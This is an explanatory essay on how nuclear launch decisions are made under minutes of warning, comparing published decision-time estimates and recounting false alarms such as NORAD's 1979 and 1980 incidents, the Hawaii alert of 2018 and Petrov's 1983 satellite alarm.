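# How people and machines fail when a nuclear decision must be made in minutes

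## The minutes available for a nuclear decision

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an enemy attack but before the attacking warheads land. American officials usually call this "launch under attack". A long-range missile takes about thirty minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, so a government that wants this option has that long to detect the attack, conclude that it is real, choose a response and get an order to its forces. The satellites, radars, computers, command posts, radio links, procedures and people that do this work are together called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. American NC3 comprises about 250 separate systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress.

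In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither Congress nor the armed forces have to agree, and neither can overrule the order, as the Congressional Research Service explains in a companion paper. American warning systems have more than once reported attacks that were not happening, so a president might have to judge very quickly whether a reported attack is real. Published estimates of the time available range from about two to twelve minutes.

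### From the first heat signal to the launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline for an attack by missiles fired from Russian territory. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, studied nuclear command for decades and campaigned against launch on warning.

A rocket burns for the first four to seven minutes of flight, and infrared sensors on American satellites detect the heat of its plume. Blair puts detection at one minute after launch. The data go at once to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado; to Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and to the command centre in the Pentagon. By minute four the warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America.

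If confidence is medium or high, officers call the president and convene an emergency conference with whichever advisers they can reach. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle (2025, *All the King's Weapons*) that in calmer circumstances the alert moves up through the ranks first, but that in a massive surprise attack the officers on duty would probably bring in the president immediately. The STRATCOM commander then has about a minute to explain the threat, the possible responses and the casualties each would cause.

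While the president thinks, a second set of sensors, large ground radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, detects the missiles in mid-flight between minutes ten and fifteen, and computers update the predicted targets. The president can choose from a book of prepared strike plans, which planners cut down to a short list after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense for a quick decision. The president can also do nothing until the warheads land.

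If the president orders a strike, staff at the Pentagon command centre check the caller's identity by asking for a code from a card that the president carries. They then send a message of about 150 characters with the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the message with codes in their safes, set the targets and turn their keys, after which nobody can recall the missiles.

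| Minutes after Russian launch | Step | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the rocket plumes | 1 |
| 1–4 | Warning teams assess the data and report their confidence | 3 |
| 4–9 | Officers reach the president and available advisers | 5 |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president | 1 |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates; radars report between minutes 10 and 15 | 7 |
| 17–18 | The president gives the order and proves his or her identity | 1 |
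| 18–20 | The Pentagon writes and sends the launch message | 2 |
| 20–22 | Crews check the message, set targets and unlock missiles | 2 |
| 22–27 | Missiles leave their silos | 5 |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land | |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire | |

The steps up to the last silo launch take 27 minutes in total, which leaves between zero and three minutes to spare. The first ten minutes pass before the president starts to deliberate, the president has seven minutes to decide, and the remaining steps take another ten.

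Blair's figures in the last row of the table show the submarines starting to fire after Russian warheads have begun to land. They can still fire then because an enemy cannot find them at sea. The seven-minute limit exists because the attack could destroy the missiles in their silos, kill the president or cut communications with the forces.

### A missile from a submarine

Blair's timeline covers only missiles launched from Russian soil. According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from a submarine close to the American coast might arrive in half the time, so about fifteen minutes. Blair's timeline has ten minutes before deliberation and ten after it, and those twenty minutes are already five more than would be available. On those numbers, the United States could not launch its whole silo force in time even if the president decided instantly.

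Suppose everyone hurries. The call reaches the president at minute four, the earliest time in Blair's range, and the briefing takes one minute. Knight-Boyle gives one minute for the command centre to send the order and as little as two for the silo missiles to fire. These steps end at minute eight and leave seven minutes for the decision. If the full five-minute salvo has to be clear before the warheads arrive, only two minutes remain. Neither figure includes time for checking the president's identity or for a slow telephone connection.

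An attack of this sort is also the most likely to target the people making the decision. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required of the Pentagon, called an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat in terms of decision time. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably go undetected for their entire flight, giving no warning at all.

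### Why the published figures differ

Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president would have "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. Ronald Reagan put the time at six minutes in his memoirs. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of under ten minutes. Andrew Brown, in an issue brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, repeats a figure of at most twelve minutes from a 2012 report by the disarmament group Global Zero. All of them except Reagan were clearly describing a missile that takes about half an hour to arrive, so flight time cannot explain why their figures differ.

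Much of the difference between estimates comes from where the clock starts. In Blair's timeline, the president gives the order at minute 17. The president has thirteen minutes if the count starts at minute four, the earliest the telephone might ring, and eight if it starts at minute nine, the latest. Starting from the end of the briefing leaves seven minutes. A president who insists on waiting for the radars has only two if they report at the late end of their range. A single timeline therefore yields nearly every number in circulation. Lewis's low figure seems to belong with the strictest count, since he subtracts the time needed to work out whether the warning is a false alarm.

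Estimates also differ on how long a launch takes, and therefore on how late the president can decide. Brown allows two minutes to launch a silo missile and twelve for a submarine missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) quotes Blair as saying that the Pentagon would act on an order in about a minute and that silo missiles would fire in two. Blair's own timeline allows ten minutes between the order and the last missile's departure. The two statements are compatible, because the shorter time is for the first missile and the longer one is for the whole salvo, but a writer who uses only the shorter time will calculate several more minutes for the president to decide.

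Outsiders cannot look up the real timings. A 2020 STRATCOM instruction, which the Nautilus Institute obtained under freedom-of-information law, requires the armed services to measure how reliably crews complete every step from the transmission of an order to the release of a weapon within a set time limit. The performance data remain classified, according to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026).

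Chambers and colleagues object to describing the decision as a straight line from warning to launch. They think officials would go back and forth between assessing the situation and working out responses. Officials might decide to use nuclear weapons, but this is not the expected result. Many crises would also be slower. Hersman, Brewer and Claeys (2020), in *NC3*, which reports on a workshop at STRATCOM, expect some to unfold over days, weeks or months, even as the warning time for a particular attack shrinks. So not every nuclear decision must be made in seven minutes, but a massive attack on the silos would still leave officials with what Chambers and colleagues call "a limited number of minutes".

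### Why silos create the pressure

The United States adopted its launch-under-attack posture in 1979, according to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu et al., 2023). American planners feared that thousands of Soviet warheads could destroy the command posts and the Minuteman missiles in their silos, leaving the country unable to retaliate.

Bombers can take off when a warning comes in, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find, but silo missiles are at known locations and can only stay there or be launched. Chambers and colleagues add that the United States has the sensors to see an attack coming and the communications to launch the missiles before it arrives, so the president could choose to do so. The pressure to launch also depends on the size of the attack. If an enemy aimed at a handful of silos, hundreds of missiles would remain and there would be little reason to rush.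 Only a massive strike that looked likely to succeed would put the president under serious pressure to launch before learning more.

A president who doubts that the command system will survive the first explosions has a second reason for haste, unrelated to silos. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) points out that if the president dies before acting, getting a usable decision from a successor will be very difficult.

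Defenders of launch under attack say that it makes an attack less attractive. An enemy who expects to destroy the missiles in their silos might hope to leave America with a much smaller force and a strong incentive to give in, but cannot count on that if the missiles may be launched before the warheads arrive. Chambers and colleagues find this persuasive and recommend keeping the capability, though they note that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it. In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to keep the capability but look for ways to reduce its role in military plans.

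Falcone and colleagues think the original reason no longer applies. They cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of silo missiles survive a first strike. They also argue that having the option makes a president more likely to use it, because waiting then looks like a choice to lose the missiles. Chambers and colleagues reply, in effect, that a president can always wait. Both sides accept that the submarines would survive. They disagree about whether a person who has just heard that several hundred missiles are about to be destroyed would feel free to let it happen, and both are guessing about psychology. Proposals to postpone the decision start from the same disagreement.

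### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

Much less is public about other countries. American missiles can reach Russia in under thirty minutes, so Russian leaders have roughly as much time to decide as American leaders. Both the 2020 and 2024 versions of Russia's published deterrence policy list reliable data on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. This allows launch on warning but doesn't commit Russia to it. China long planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a shift towards launch on warning, supported by new silo fields and early-warning satellites.

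India and Pakistan have far less time. A rough estimate treats the missile as a projectile launched at 45 degrees, which stays in the air for √(2R/g), where R is the distance and g is the acceleration of gravity. New Delhi and Islamabad are about 700 kilometres apart, which gives a little over six minutes, plus perhaps a minute for the rocket to burn. If a warning team filed its first report at minute four, as in the American system, about three minutes would be left. Both countries place nuclear decisions under collective bodies led by the prime minister, and both keep their command posts close to their political centres, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. It is hard to see how a committee could meet, judge a warning and order a launch in three minutes.

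### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can raise a false alarm by reporting an attack when there is none, or miss an attack by failing to report a real one in time for anyone to believe it. The president's corresponding mistakes are launching at an enemy who has not attacked and holding back while real warheads are on their way.

No setting of the system avoids both false alarms and missed attacks. Suppose the sensors and analysts together produce a measure x of the strength of the evidence, and people believe an attack is under way whenever x reaches a threshold c. The chance of a false alarm is the probability that x ≥ c when there is no attack, and the chance of a missed attack is the probability that x < c when there is one. Lowering c means that people miss fewer real attacks but believe more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Only better evidence can reduce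 both errors together, and gathering it usually takes time.

The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Acting on a false alarm may start a nuclear war. If a president dismisses a real attack, the country loses silo missiles and perhaps the president, but its submarines can still retaliate. This is a strong argument for a high threshold in any country with survivable forces, meaning weapons that can strike back after an attack. The argument is weaker if leaders might be unable to communicate with the submarines. How often false alarms would pass the threshold is a separate calculation.

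The main American safeguard against false alarms is the two-sensor rule, which officials call "dual phenomenology". Two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, must register an attack before the system treats it as a viable threat. Sunlight can resemble the heat of a rocket plume on an infrared sensor, for example, but it should not produce a radar echo.

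By Blair's figures, the president hears about the attack by minute nine, but the radars do not confirm it until between minutes ten and fifteen, so the emergency conference begins on satellite data alone. The rule governs what officers may report as a confirmed attack. It does not bind the president, who, as Knight-Boyle warns, could in principle order a launch before radar confirmation. Even when satellites and radars both confirm an attack, they cannot distinguish nuclear warheads from conventional ones.

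Chambers and colleagues consider a massive launch on a false warning extremely unlikely. They write that officers have identified every past false missile warning before it reached the point of a presidential decision, and that analysts also weigh each warning against the international situation. That last check helps in quiet times, when a surprise attack would make no sense, but in a crisis it would make a false warning easier to believe, because an attack would seem plausible. Knight-Boyle raises the same worry about the mistaken alert of January 2018, when an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency told the whole state that a missile was on its way. The armed forces had detected nothing, and no nuclear decision was in question, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correcting text message, longer than a missile takes to arrive from Russia.

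### Who does what

The first minute or two is mostly automated. Sensors collect heat signals and radar echoes, and software turns them into tracks, classifies the objects and predicts where they will land. Officers then judge whether the result is believable, using intelligence reports and their knowledge of how the equipment misbehaves. The president makes the decision and need not consult advisers. Blair (2020) stresses in *Loose Cannons* that advisers have no formal part in authorizing the order. In exercises and real alerts, some advisers have failed to join the call in time.

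People are also involved after the order is given, but they have very little room for judgement. Launch officers underground do not know why an order has come. A squadron of fifty missiles has five crews of two, and Knight-Boyle notes that the votes of two crews are enough to launch, so six of the ten officers could refuse without stopping it. These rules guard against a broken link or a reluctant crew, but they cannot correct a mistaken order. Hayes finds that STRATCOM's method for calculating the probability that a weapon will reach its target also assumes that the order was valid. People therefore have to raise any doubts about a warning before minute 17.

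Engineers say a system has a human in the loop when it cannot act until a person approves. The American procedure for launching nuclear weapons meets that definition, and would still meet it if the president had thirty seconds to decide. The value of that approval depends on whether the person has the time and information to refuse.

One threat to that is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one would check other evidence. Falcone and colleagues explain how it could arise in a warning centre. An operator who looks at raw radar data has to decide whether it shows a missile, but one whose software reports only "attack" or "no attack" has much less information to judge from. The software will also have been right every day for years, because on nearly every day the correct answer is "no attack". That record is almost no evidence of how the software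 would perform on the day it reported a missile.

In a common-cause failure, one fault corrupts several checks that look independent. NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon all receive the same satellite data. If those data are wrong, all three command centres can make the same mistake, and a president on the telephone would take their agreement as confirmation.

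## False attack data at the North American warning centre, 1979 and 1980

In October 1960 an American early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, and the warning system reported a missile attack. People quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers on false warnings. The echoes were real, but the system misclassified them, probably because of their timing. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, while an echo from a missile 5,000 kilometres away takes about a thirtieth of a second. A radar sends many pulses in 2.6 seconds. If its computer assumes that every echo belongs to a recent pulse, it will place the rising Moon at the distance of a missile.

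In November 1979 and June 1980, NORAD computers sent other command posts false reports of a Soviet attack, although no satellite or radar had detected one.

### Three levels of conference

Four command posts assessed warnings at the time: NORAD, the Pentagon command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, a forerunner of STRATCOM that ran the bombers and silo missiles. When data looked threatening or merely odd, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference followed, which brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and began the first measures to protect the forces. The president joined only at the last level, the missile attack conference. Nobody had ever convened one, according to *Recent False Alerts from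 the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators to the Senate Armed Services Committee (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

At the lowest level, Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they counted 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats, or one of the latter every two or three days. The satellites compared each heat source with the known signatures of Soviet missiles, but other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar. Engineers kept the sensors sensitive to avoid missing a launch, so officers had to evaluate the detections.

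Few of these conferences were false alarms in the ordinary sense. Marsh, a naval officer, points out in the thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985) that NORAD was calibrating more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling a conference. The record included even test launches that intelligence had predicted. Estimates of the risk of accidental war that use the raw counts therefore include a lot of routine work.

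Threat assessment conferences were much rarer. The table lists five from 1978 to 1980. The first comes from *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978), a memo by William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Hart and Goldwater list the other four.

| Date | What set off the conference | Was there a real object? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June 1978 | A computer mistake in a radar system in North Dakota | Unclear |
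| 3 October 1979 | An Oregon radar took a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine missile | Yes |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered NORAD's computers | No |
| 14 March 1980 | Soviet submarines fired four missiles in training, and one projected path reached North America | Yes |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip altered messages leaving NORAD | No |

The 1978 conference lasted seven minutes. Odom noted that an attack had looked very unlikely from the start, because the North Dakota radar was among the last sensors a real missile would reach.

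At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Odom to tell him that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Odom wrote that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that only one of three west coast radars had reported it, but with high confidence (Odom, 1979). Procedure called for the duty officers to bring in Brzezinski and the defence secretary as well. They considered it, but did not call Brzezinski. Odom told Brzezinski that the experience was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

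### Exercise data on the live display, November 1979

NORAD processed its warnings on a system called 427M, which had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. Engineers were still developing it and tested new software on the computers used to watch for a real attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the audit office of Congress, then called the General Accounting Office, describes this arrangement. NORAD had recommended a separate computer for testing but could not get the money.

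On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack passed from a test into the live warning display. Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, and accounts such as *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) still repeat a version of this. The National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. The simulation was software already running on the 427M computers, and NORAD could not afterwards reproduce what moved it to the operational display. Four months later, NORAD's commander was still unsure whether to blame a person, a computer or both.

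Defence secretary Harold Brown gave Carter a detailed account, which survives with a covering memo in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). The display at NORAD showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A headline on another National Security Archive posting gives the total as 1,400. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false and began procedures for a mass raid, while an officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference.

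Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the sensor data did not match the warning. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected none of the submarine missiles on NORAD's display. Inconsistencies also began to emerge at NORAD after about a minute, and the conference concluded less than six minutes after the first alarm that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD was confident after eight minutes that there was no attack. The six- and eight-minute figures may differ because the first ends with the conference's conclusion and the second with NORAD's formal assessment.

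The officers at SAC and the Pentagon could see the contradiction because they had two separate displays of any submarine attack. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and the newer coastal radars sent their data directly to all four command posts, and that NORAD also processed this data and sent its own version to the other posts. Data from the other radars, including those that would track missiles from Soviet territory, went only to NORAD.

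Wright observes that the warning did not look like a local glitch, because it appeared at several command posts. But this was a common-cause failure in which every post displayed the same bad data from NORAD, so their agreement was not evidence of an attack. The direct feeds from the sensors were strong evidence because the simulated data had not passed through them.

Accounts disagree about the military response. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him aboard. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says that bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Harold Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no American nuclear force had raised its alert. Brown had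 a motive to reassure Carter, but he wrote within two weeks, in a secret memo that Carter could check, so his account is probably more accurate. Official accounts did contain mistakes, however. The State Department told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but there had been no such alert.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested to Carter on 14 November that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had informed top American leaders. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Brezhnev had a point. Shulman wrote that such alarms were not rare and that the "complacency about handling them" disturbed him.

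### Twos in place of zeros, June 1980

The next failure happened after NORAD's computers had finished analysing the data. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles launched. A chip in the multiplexer, the communications device that assembled the messages, began to replace some of the zeros with twos at random. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200, and the errors differed from one command post to the next. NORAD could not see the errors because it had no display of what it was transmitting.

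A minor episode on 28 May was the first sign of the trouble. According to Hart and Goldwater, at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller nonetheless ordered the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because any bombers still on the ground when the warheads landed would be lost.

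SAC's display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. Next the display showed missiles launched from Soviet territory, and later the Pentagon's display showed missiles launched from submarines. The Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference, at which everybody agreed that the data were wrong. He then raised it to a threat assessment conference, to end the incident by making sure that all parties knew there was no attack. But such a conference routinely included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours.

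Officers told the Senate investigators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were erroneous. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a plausible attack, and SAC and the Pentagon were receiving different numbers. *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (Bartholomew, 1980), a State Department memo, says each June alarm lasted about three minutes. That figure must exclude the time spent looking for the cause and returning the forces to normal.

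NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error came back at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and SAC and the Pentagon again received reports of Soviet missiles. Bomber crews started their engines again, but this time officers did not escalate to a threat assessment conference and the president's command aircraft did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). NORAD then switched to a backup computer.

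Investigators traced both alarms to the chip, which cost 46 cents, but they were less certain of the cause than the newspapers suggested. In July Harold Brown reported to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### The night call to Zbigniew Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, a former member of the White House staff who later ran the CIA. In the passage that the National Security Archive reproduces, Odom wakes Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning and tells him that about 250 Soviet missiles are on their way. Brzezinski knows that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and asks Odom to call again to confirm the launch and the targets. Odom calls back and reports 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski is convinced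 that the United States must hit back. He does not wake his wife, because he expects everyone to be dead in half an hour. A minute before he plans to telephone Carter, Odom calls a third time to say that other warning systems have detected nothing.

The Archive and Inter Press Service dated the call to 9 November 1979. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019), a nearly identical article published weeks later, dates it to 3 June 1980.

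Gates's account fits the June alarm better than the November one. The alarm of 3 June began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, and the National Security Archive quotes Odom as having monitored the Pentagon's conference call that night and found it "eerie". The figure of 2,200 also fits, because the faulty chip produced numbers containing only twos and zeros, although the examples in the records have only three digits. The November display apparently showed 1,400 missiles. However, Gates attributes the alarm to an exercise tape, which was the cause in November. He or Brzezinski may have attached that better-known explanation to the June call.

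Even then the story is hard to confirm. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him. Neither Harold Brown's account of the November alarm nor the Senate report on the June one mentions any call to Brzezinski, and officers disbelieved the alarm within minutes, which left little time for three calls with pauses between them. The call probably took place in some form on 3 June, but Brzezinski's recollection is the only source for the single minute to spare. Carter was certainly not part of it. He read a fact sheet about the incident on the morning of 5 June and had two questions, which Brzezinski (1980) passed to the defence secretary.

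### The repairs

After the November alarm, NORAD built a separate $16 million centre for developing and testing software, so that nobody would need to run a simulated attack on the live computers. The centre began work in September 1980.

After the June fault, NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. New software traced each message through its preparation to make sure the output matched the input, and a display at NORAD showed the outgoing messages. NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sending computer calculates a number from a message's contents and attaches it. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, so a stray two produces a mismatch. GAO concluded that the lack of adequate checks on outgoing messages had allowed the June alarms.

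SAC also changed its procedure. Previously, its duty officer had to send crews to their aircraft at any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors. This raised the threshold for action but would have left the bombers slightly less time in a real attack.

GAO judged that the November and June failures could have been prevented, but it expected sensors to sometimes misread real objects again because no system could cover every exception. According to a summary of their testimony in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, auditors said four years later that false events were still occurring.

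Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June incidents had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, since senior civilian and military leaders would have had to take many more steps before any bomber left on an attack. GAO told Congress in the later testimony that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be true if GAO meant scrambling the bombers. Time quotes a memo in which Harold Brown told Carter that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer information.

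### How officers recognised the false data

The machines indicated no uncertainty in any of these cases. NORAD's display in November showed a complete attack, the altered messages in June contained definite numbers of missiles, and the Oregon radar assigned high confidence to a piece of space debris. The officers in November and June had a second source of information that the fault had not affected, and procedures that gave them time to check it. Harold Brown and the two senators gave the usual explanation for why nothing worse happened, which is human judgement, but the officers did not have to rely on a hunch. In three of the four false alarms that PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* examines, space-based sensors settled the question by showing no attack.

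This check worked because the sensor data were correct and the errors arose later. If a satellite had falsely reported launches, the officers would have had to wait for radar. The Soviet officer who faced a satellite alarm in 1983 was in roughly that position.

The June data were also easy to disbelieve, because random twos do not look like a war plan. The November data came from a simulation designed to look like one, and the conference took nearly six minutes to dismiss them. Under the shortened timetable for missiles fired from submarines close to the coast, the president is phoned at minute four, so Carter might have been on the line before the conference had finished.

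The political setting also helped. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same errors could have ended worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment. Such a coincidence is plausible, since Soviet submarines had fired four missiles in training less than three months before the June alarms. A real launch on the satellite display would have seemed to support NORAD's false count.

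Hart and Goldwater raised the opposite danger, that a false alarm could lead to a missed attack. They noticed some confusion at the command posts even after everyone had agreed that the June data were false, and asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed bad data. Officers who had just spent several minutes establishing that one set of missiles wasn't real might have been slow to believe reports of another.

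### The Hawaii alert of January 2018

The false missile warning in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 began with a person's mistake, which the computer system passed on. A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency started an unannounced drill by playing a recording presented as a message from the military. It included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "this is not a drill", and one employee thought the attack was real. At 8:07 a.m. he selected the live alert, clicked to confirm it and sent the warning to the whole state.

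The Federal Communications Commission investigated and blamed human error and inadequate safeguards. The software did not clearly separate tests from live alerts, and it asked for the same confirmation in both cases. One employee could send a statewide warning without anyone else's approval. The agency that sent the alert had also not prepared a procedure or message for correcting a false one.

The agency quickly checked with an independent source, the military's Pacific Command, and by about 8:10 had confirmed that there was no missile. But residents could not see the military's sensor data, and the correction did not reach their phones until 8:45.

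## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

The officers who dismissed the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 could check a faulty computer's warnings against sensors that were working properly. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had to judge an alarm that came from the sensors themselves. The satellite warning system had reported five American missile launches, and he told his superiors that the alarm was false. In January 1995 Russian radar crews tracked a real rocket, launched by scientists in Norway, but did not know what it was.

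### How the Oko satellites watched for launches

Soviet radars around the edge of the country could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave the leadership perhaps fifteen minutes of warning. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the Soviet Union built the Oko satellites to extend this to about thirty minutes by detecting rockets as they took off. The satellites followed elongated orbits and took turns watching the American missile fields.

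The satellite on watch that night, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres above the Earth. From there, the missile fields lay at the edge of the visible globe. The designers had chosen this slanting view because sunlight reflected from the ground at such a low angle passes through a lot of air, which absorbs much of it before it can confuse an infrared sensor. A rocket soon climbs above the thickest air, so its plume should stand out.

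This arrangement fails with high clouds because there is little air above them to absorb the light. They usually do no harm, since clouds scatter sunlight in every direction and little of it reaches the satellite. Forden and colleagues think that the sun, the satellite and some high clouds over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana happened to line up, as they can near the autumn equinox. The clouds then acted as mirrors and sent far more light than usual into the sensor. As different clouds caught the sun, the computer counted first one launch and eventually five.

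Forden and colleagues call this a guess, and they were not certain that there were high clouds over the base. But it fits what happened afterwards. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite at a fixed point over the eastern Atlantic. A reflection that dazzles one sensor will miss a sensor somewhere else, so engineers who suspected reflections would have wanted a second view.

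### What Petrov knew and reported

Petrov was an engineer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department responsible for the system's algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning its software, but he also took regular twelve-hour shifts at the satellite control centre south of Moscow. Chatham House, a London research institute, says he was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill.

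Shortly after midnight the alarm indicated a single missile launch from the United States. The computer gave this detection its highest reliability rating, shown as a 3 on the console. Within minutes the system indicated more launches, and the warning changed to a missile attack. The software automatically sent the alarm to the next command post and apparently on to the General Staff, which ran the Soviet armed forces. Petrov, who had no means of launching anything, was responsible for telling the officers above him whether to believe the alarm.

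His crew tested the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. This could not rule out a false alarm because, according to the reflection theory, the satellite had measured real light and the program had classified it by the rules its programmers had given it.

Operators could next check the computer's conclusion against the picture from the satellite's sensors, but accounts of this check differ. Podvig writes that the picture did not confirm a launch, while Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented a visual check. The difference matters because a missing plume is evidence against a launch only if the view was clear. Chatham House also reports that readings from other Oko satellites matched the original warning. This is hard to reconcile with a false alarm caused by a reflection, which should have reached a satellite in only one position. The details come mainly from interviews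 that Petrov gave years later, so some confusion is unsurprising.

Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He later said he had thought the odds were "50/50", so his report was much more definite than his belief. It may still have been the right report, because passing on his uncertainty would have left the judgement to people who knew less about the software than he did.

According to Forden and colleagues, Petrov believed the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat for a system that others had rushed into service. He told the *Moscow News* in 2004 that if the authorities had decorated him, others would have had to take the blame, above all the eminent scientists behind the system. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, from the memoirs of Yuri Votintsev, a retired general.

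### Petrov's reasons

The reason Petrov stressed most was the number of missiles. He believed the United States would begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, because it would need to cripple the Soviet Union before the Soviets could retaliate, and five missiles could not do that.

This was a sensible guess about American planning, and a rough calculation shows how much depended on it. Suppose that before counting the missiles Petrov thought a real attack and a fault equally likely, and that half of all faults would produce five launches or fewer but only one American attack in fifty would start that way. The odds in favour of a fault are then 0.5 ÷ 0.02, or 25 to 1. If one attack in four started with a few missiles, perhaps to destroy command posts or radars before the main salvo, the odds fall to 2 to 1. These numbers are invented, but Petrov had no real ones to use. In 1995 Russian officers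 worried about a single rocket because it could have been this kind of opening strike.

Counting missiles would also have given the wrong answer at NORAD in November 1979, when simulated data showed an attack on the scale everybody expected of a real one. A small number of missiles could also mean an accidental launch rather than a false alarm. If an American crew had fired five missiles by mistake, the Soviet Union would have had good reason not to retaliate, but a report that the missiles did not exist would have been wrong.

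Petrov also distrusted the system because it was new. The Soviet military had formally accepted it only in December 1982, and operators knew that it produced false alarms. That was a good reason to give any alarm from it less weight, but it would have applied equally to a true alarm. Chatham House mentions that twelve Oko satellites had already failed by then. A satellite that stops working is more likely to miss an attack than to report a false one, so those failures were a poor reason to suspect this particular alarm.

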